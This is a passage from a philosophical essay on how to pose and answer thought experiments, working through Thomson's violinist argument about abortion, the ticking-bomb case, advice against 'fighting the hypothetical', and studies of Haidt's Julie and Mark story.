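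McMahan argues that actual events bring historical associations and irrelevant details, while two invented cases can differ in only one respect. A public argument may need such cases. Two people who disagree about torture might differ over whether it works, whether guilty people lose their protection, or whether the state can be trusted with the power. If they discuss only real atrocities, they may never find out which. If both accept torture in the ticking-bomb case, they know that they disagree about something other than whether torture is ever permissible, and can discuss that instead.

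Political theorists have begun to look for ways to tell helpful scenarios from harmful ones. Mathias Thaler's *Unhinged Frames* (2018) assesses the use of thought experiments in political theory. Like a frame, a scenario directs attention to what is inside it, so a listener can ask what the author has left out and whether including it would change the answer. A listener can also ask whose position the scenario puts us in. The ticking bomb puts us in the position of the official who decides, and almost never in that of the forty-nine captives who know nothing. A scenario is more useful if it shows the audience something they had overlooked, as Bonnefon and colleagues' cyclist does, than if it only makes an existing fear more vivid.

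Someone who tells the story of the kidnapped girl could first ask whether the police may ever read a suspect's messages, and most listeners would say yes. To let them judge a law that weakens encryption, the speaker would then have to add that the law applies to everybody's messages, that criminals and foreign governments may find the same weakness, and that the kidnapper can switch to software from another country.

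## How to answer a thought experiment

People who pose a thought experiment about a kidnapped girl or a runaway trolley usually want a yes or a no. But at least six replies are possible, and each commits the person who gives it to something different.

| Reply | When it is fair |
|---|---|
| Accept the verdict and change your view | Your view covered the case, and you can find no fault in the case |
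| Accept the verdict but deny that it carries over | You can name a difference between the scenario and the target question, and explain why it matters |
| Accept the unwelcome implication and keep your view | Your reasons for the view are stronger than your confidence in the verdict |
| Offer a counter thought experiment | Your scenario tests the same step of the argument as the original |
| Ask for missing details | Different answers would lead you to different verdicts |
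| Refuse the scenario | It contradicts itself, assumes what it is supposed to show, or is too confusing to judge |

Philosophers call accepting an unwelcome implication "biting the bullet". People can easily mistake one of these replies for another. Someone who says that being connected to a violinist is nothing like being pregnant may think they have refuted Thomson's verdict about the violinist, when they have only denied that it applies to pregnancy.

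### Thomson's target

The argument that Thomson attacked in 1971 runs roughly like this:

1. A fetus is a person from conception.
2. Every person has a right to life.
3. A woman has a right to decide what happens in and to her body.
4. A person's right to life outweighs another person's right to decide what happens in and to her body.
5. Therefore abortion is wrong.

Thomson doubted line 1 but granted it for the sake of argument, and used the violinist case to challenge line 4. The violinist is certainly a person with a right to life, and your only competing claim is your right to decide what happens to your body. Line 4 therefore implies that you must stay connected to him for nine months, or nine years if he needs that long. Thomson thought this was outrageous, and most readers agree.

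Goffi and Roux trace the trouble to an ambiguity in "right to life", which can mean a right not to be arbitrarily killed or a right to receive whatever support one needs to stay alive. In the first sense, line 4 is plausible, since nobody may kill a stranger just to exercise their own freedom. But it then applies to unplugging the violinist only if unplugging him is arbitrary killing. In the second sense, line 4 implies that you must stay plugged in, but few people would accept it without serious qualifications. The argument sounds convincing because readers accept line 4 in the first sense and apply it in the second.

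Anyone who believed line 4 as it stands should accept the verdict and change their view. They may still think abortion is wrong, but they need another argument. As Boonin (1997) explains, Thomson compares a woman who continues a pregnancy to a Good Samaritan, who helps someone in need who has no right to that help. Thomson also accepted that refusing help can be indecent even when nobody has a right to it. She thought that if the violinist needed your kidneys for only an hour, you ought to let him use them, but he would still have no right to them.

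Utilitarians can accept the unwelcome implication instead. Peter Singer says in *Practical Ethics* that you ought to stay connected to the violinist if unplugging yourself would have worse consequences overall. He still does not oppose abortion, because he thinks a fetus has much less to lose than the violinist.

Goffi and Roux also consider someone who says the music lovers may use your body because the violinist's talent is a gift from God. They think this person has gone out of bounds, since both sides had agreed to argue in terms of rights. She is free to reject those terms, but she should say so, because Thomson's argument was not addressed to her. Someone who thinks the violinist has a right to your kidneys, however, is still arguing about rights and disagrees only with the verdict.

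### The kidnapping and the people-seeds

The most common objection is that the kidnapping resembles only pregnancy after rape. People who raise it accept Thomson's verdict but deny that it carries over to other pregnancies. If the verdict is right, though, line 4 is false, because it applies to everyone with a right to life, however they came to need another person's body. Anyone who grants line 1 and allows abortion after rape must also reject line 4, because a fetus conceived through rape would have the same right to life as any other. The objector has to replace line 4 with a narrower principle, such as that you owe the use of your body to someone whose need you knowingly risked creating.

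In 1973 the philosopher Mary Anne Warren supported this objection with a counter thought experiment. Suppose the members of a society of music lovers agree to draw lots whenever a violinist falls ill, and the loser is made the only person who can save him. You joined voluntarily, knowing the rules, and you lost the draw. It is much less clear that you may unplug yourself. Warren did not oppose abortion. She thought Thomson's defence covered too few pregnancies, and that a better one would have to deny that a fetus is a person.

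Thomson had already tried to extend her argument with another story, in which people-seeds drift in the air like pollen and take root in carpets and upholstery. You don't want children, so you fit your windows with the best mesh screens you can buy. Very rarely a screen is defective, and one day a seed gets in through one and starts to grow. Thomson thinks the person-plant has no right to use your house, even though you opened the window knowing that screens can fail.

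A critic could say that you should have lived with bare floors or sealed windows. Thomson answers that by the same reasoning a woman could be blamed for a pregnancy after rape, since she could have had a hysterectomy or never left home without an army. If her verdict is right, it covers pregnancies in which contraception failed, but it doesn't cover people who leave their windows open without screens. Thomson also allowed that in some cases a fetus might have a right to use the woman's body.

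The post on the blog Thing of Things that criticised the ticking bomb also argues that people-seeds are a bad thought experiment, because a good one should be easy to understand and this one requires us to imagine embryos as pollen that grows on carpets, where not even plants grow. Refusing the scenario on these grounds is too quick, because Thomson's argument does not depend on how the seeds take root.

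Asking for missing details weakens Thomson's people-seeds argument more. She doesn't say whether you can move the plant outdoors without killing it, how long it will need the house, or, most importantly, what it looks like when you pull it up. Thomson has granted that a fetus is a person from conception, so the seedling must be a person too, but a reader who pictures a small green shoot will easily accept removing it. Suppose instead that a baby has got past your locks during a snowstorm and will die if you put it outside. Most people would say that you have to let it stay until the storm is over. Thomson could correctly reply that sharing a house is much less of a burden than sharing a body. But our verdict on the people-seeds case still depends partly on how we picture the seedling, so it supports her conclusion less than it seemed to.

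Boonin's article addresses the objection that a woman who had sex voluntarily is responsible for the fetus's need. He distinguishes responsibility for someone's existence from responsibility for their needing your help, given that they exist. A case by Harry Silverstein shows the difference. You are the violinist's doctor, and years ago you saved his life with the only drug that could cure him, knowing that it might one day damage his kidneys. His kidneys have now failed, and only you can keep him alive. You are responsible for his still being alive, but you could not have saved him without that risk. It seems you still don't owe him the use of your kidneys for nine months. Similarly, a woman could not have conceived a fetus that did not need her body.

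This is a good answer to the claim that causing someone to exist in need is just like injuring them, but it may prove too much. Parents could not have had a newborn that did not need feeding either, yet most people think the parents owe it food partly because they brought it into the world.

### Parents and strangers

Another objection is that the violinist is a stranger, whereas a pregnant woman is the fetus's mother. Thomson replied that nobody has a special responsibility for another person without having taken it on, openly or by implication. She thought parents who take a baby home have done so, but a woman who tried not to become pregnant has not. Goffi and Roux instead defend her by arguing that a thought experiment can leave things out, as a real experiment does, and that the language of rights separates what people owe each other from how they are related or what they feel.

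The second defence is weak, because many people think that children have rights against their parents. Courts make fathers pay support for children they never agreed to have, whether or not they feel any affection for them. A better way to test the objection is to imagine that the violinist is your son. Many readers will now think that you ought to stay connected, but fewer will think that the hospital may keep you there by force. Similarly, the law in Britain and the United States requires parents to feed and house their children, but not to give them a kidney.

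Some opponents of abortion respond with a thought experiment in which a blizzard traps a woman in a cabin with a stranger's baby. There is no milk, but she can breastfeed. Most people think she must feed the baby, which makes it hard to claim that nobody ever owes a stranger the use of their body. But breastfeeding for a few weeks is less of a burden than pregnancy, so someone can agree that she must feed the baby and still side with Thomson. They then disagree with Thomson's opponents about how much we can demand of a person, a question that line 4 doesn't address.

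### Killing and letting die

The remaining objection, which Philippa Foot made in 1984, is that unplugging the violinist only lets him die of a kidney disease, while an abortion kills a fetus that was in no danger. Like the objections about the kidnapping and about parents, it denies that the verdict carries over to abortion but doesn't repair line 4, because that line doesn't distinguish killing from letting die. The hospital director in Thomson's story says that unplugging yourself would kill the violinist, but readers don't have to accept that description.

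The objection combines two differences, which we can test one at a time, starting with the method. Suppose you could free yourself only by stabbing the violinist. Many people who would unplug him would hesitate to stab him, so the method seems to matter. If it does, the objection is stronger against surgical methods that destroy the fetus than against abortion pills, which end the support that the woman's body provides.

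The other difference is that the violinist was already ill. Suppose instead that he was healthy until the music lovers connected him to you while he slept, and that the connection permanently shut down his kidneys. He was in no danger before and would be in none now if you stayed. That doesn't seem to oblige you to stay, since you had no more to do with connecting him than he did. If that is right, Foot's point about where the danger comes from matters less than it appears, at least when someone else created the dependence.

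People can also reject Thomson's verdicts without opposing abortion. Someone could hold that you must stay connected to the violinist and leave the people-seed in the carpet, but point out that these cases differ from pregnancy. If those differences prevent Thomson's verdicts from applying to pregnancy, they may also prevent the opposite verdicts from applying.

### Refusing the scenario

A reader could have told Thomson's hospital to use a dialysis machine, since they existed in 1971. That would save everyone in the story but wouldn't help anyone think about abortion. *A note on hypotheticals*, which PhilGoetz posted in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, argues that a solution to an imagined problem is useful only if it also solves the original problem when we translate it back. The dialysis machine would translate into an artificial womb, which no doctor can offer a woman in early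 pregnancy.

The usual advice on forums like LessWrong is not to "fight the hypothetical". *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical*, a 2012 LessWrong post by a user called TimS, explains this with a legal example. Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside, and Charlie dies. Bob had thrown salt over his shoulder and sincerely believed that this would protect everyone in the building. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal law, Bob killed Charlie knowingly only if he was aware that his act was practically certain to kill Charlie. He was not aware, so he is not guilty of a knowing killing. A student might object that no jury would believe Bob. That is true of juries, but it changes the subject, which was the meaning of "knowing". TimS later added that changing the subject is sometimes justified, as long as people notice that they are doing it and give a reason.

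In 2009 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed checking your own excuses by answering the version of the case that is least convenient for you, in which the fact you are relying on is false. He had asked a friend whether a doctor may kill a healthy traveller and use his organs to save ten patients. The friend replied that the organs probably wouldn't be compatible, which was correct but avoided the moral question. When you assume that the organs are compatible, you can either reject the argument altogether, or accept it and say which fact stops it from applying to the real world.

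The rule is most useful when the answer affects what to do next. Suppose someone refuses to give money to poor countries because corrupt rulers will steal it. In the least convenient version, a charity is certain to deliver the help. If they would still refuse, corruption was not their reason. If they would give, they should look for a country where the rulers don't steal.

Both sides can apply the rule to Thomson's violinist case. Critics who rely on the difference between killing and letting die can ask themselves whether they would permit an abortion that only detached the fetus. Thomson's supporters can ask themselves whether they would still unplug the violinist if he were their own child, they had caused his illness, and he needed only one more day.

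Alexander's rule needs a limit, because we can always make a scenario more inconvenient. One commenter on TimS's post notes that for any way of making decisions, we can imagine a powerful being who punishes people for using it. Imagining such a being doesn't help us judge which way is best. It is better to change only the fact that the objection relied on.

Another commenter remembers a quiz in which the only way to save five children from a burning building was to stab a fireman and pull him off his ladder, so that his body would break their fall. People taking the quiz had to assume that this would certainly work, but the commenter doubted that he could ever be more than 1 per cent confident in such a plan. His complaint is reasonable if the quiz was meant to reveal how people make moral decisions, because being ready to stab a fireman on the strength of a clever plan is a dangerous habit.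 A simpler story would have been enough to find out only whether people think one death is better than five.

### Scenarios that deserve refusal

Some scenarios contradict themselves. If someone asks what would happen if a rock's mass doubled while its volume and density stayed the same, we can only point out that mass is volume times density. But people also call scenarios incoherent when they are merely unlikely. Consider a society in which a few people hold all the power and never violate anyone's rights. The objection that rulers with that much power always abuse it is a claim about human behaviour, not evidence of a contradiction. The description contradicts itself only if people have a right to share in power. Otherwise, we can still say whether such a society would be good or whether anything would be missing from it.

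A scenario may also assume what it is meant to show. If someone answers Thomson by asking us to imagine a mother who murders her child for convenience, the word "murders" already assumes that the act is wrong. We can accept the rest of the story and reject that description.

Sometimes the problem is how the questioner plans to use the answer. A commenter on TimS's post gives an example from gun control, "what if having a gun was the only way to kill Hitler?" Nearly everyone would want the gun, but that doesn't settle whether a country should license firearms. Another commenter thinks people resist hypotheticals mainly because they expect someone to use their answer against them. It is usually safe to answer if you also state the answer's limits. Here, you could say that you would want the gun but that the case has little to do with licensing.

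The questioner can help by asking exactly what they want to know. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. It is better to ask which choice gives the better chance of winning the car than to ask "Would you switch?", which someone could answer by saying they would rather have a goat. Similarly, "Does the violinist have a right to your kidneys?" is a better question than "What would you do?", because many people would stay connected to him out of kindness.

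### Julie and Mark

Readers may also unintentionally fail to accept a stipulation. This seems to happen with Jonathan Haidt's story about the brother and sister, Julie and Mark. In the story, they use two kinds of contraception, and keeping the secret makes them feel even closer.

Haidt and two colleagues asked people whether this was wrong, and an interviewer challenged those who said it was. Many mentioned birth defects or damage to the relationship, and the interviewer reminded them that the story had ruled these out. At first 20 per cent said Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong, and by the end 32 per cent did. Many of the others admitted they couldn't explain their verdict but said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and took it as evidence that moral judgements come from quick feelings such as disgust, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

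Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suggested that people had good reasons but the interviewer would not accept them. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were. The students mostly believed the couple would keep their secret, but tended not to believe the sex would be harmless. In a second study, people showed all the signs of being dumbfounded and admitted they had no reasons, even though they had some that the counterarguments did not affect. They later took back that admission.

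In a third study, Royzman and colleagues found only 14 people who accepted that the act was harmless and did not think it broke a moral rule. Three of them still disapproved of it. After asking further questions, the researchers concluded that almost nobody was truly dumbfounded.

Part of this result depends on what counts as a reason. Royzman and colleagues count the belief that incest is wrong in itself, whatever its effects, as a reason. Haidt's interviewer would have asked why it is wrong, and many people would have had no answer. Cillian McHugh and other psychologists have since argued that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire does not show that the judgement was based on it. The study still shows that many readers were judging a different story from the one Haidt wrote, but it does not prove that feelings play no part.

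They may have been unable to do otherwise. Royzman and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which people read cases suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The researchers then told them that the evidence was worthless, but most kept much the same belief. If people cannot drop a belief they formed a few minutes ago, they will find it even harder to drop their lifelong beliefs about families.

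A reader who doubts that the people in the story would be unharmed should say so, then say whether they would still object if no one were harmed and, if so, why. Anyone who uses the story should ask whether people believe its stipulations before deciding that they have no reasons for objecting.

### Fair play

*Suppositions In Argumentative Discussions* (2014) treats a thought experiment as three moves in a discussion. One side proposes that both talk for a while as if the scenario were true, the other accepts, and the first then uses the scenario in an argument of the form "if this were so, then that would follow". In print, a writer has to take the reader's silence as acceptance.

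On this account, accepting a scenario means agreeing to a rule of discussion. It doesn't commit us to believing the stipulations or to accepting the verdict, which the author has yet to argue for. In Jackson's case, we can agree to talk as if Mary knew every physical fact without agreeing that she learns something when she sees a tomato. A reader who never accepted the scenario has not lost the argument. An author who adds a stipulation partway through has to ask readers to accept that too.

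Karl Popper demanded that idealisations in thought experiments be "concessions to the opponent or at least acceptable to the opponent", as Goffi and Roux quote him. Thomson follows this rule when she grants that a fetus is a person, since that makes her task harder. Three other features of her case make it easier: you are kidnapped, the violinist is a stranger, and he is already ill. Her critics had not agreed to any of these, and their three main objections are about them. We can use the rule to quickly find what to vary in an unfamiliar case, by looking for the stipulations that help the author and asking what happens without them. In a ticking-bomb story, the obvious one is that it is certain that the prisoner knows where the bomb is.

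Readers who answer a thought experiment with one of their own have an easier task than its author did. James Robert Brown, who thinks that some thought experiments reveal laws of nature, compares a counter thought experiment to the defence in a criminal trial. The defence lawyer only needs another account of what happened that is plausible enough to leave the jury with a reasonable doubt. Similarly, Dennett's blue banana only has to make us less sure that Mary would learn something, not prove that she would learn nothing.

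This is fair when the original thought experiment claims to be a proof. Thomson's violinist works the same way against line 4, since her opponents claimed their conclusion followed and she only had to show that it might not. But the doubt has to concern the step the argument needs. Warren's lottery raises a doubt about whether Thomson's verdict covers people who knowingly took a risk, but it does not restore line 4. The comparison with a trial also fails when people have to decide what to do, because a jury in doubt can acquit, while a parliament in doubt about abortion still has to have some law on it.
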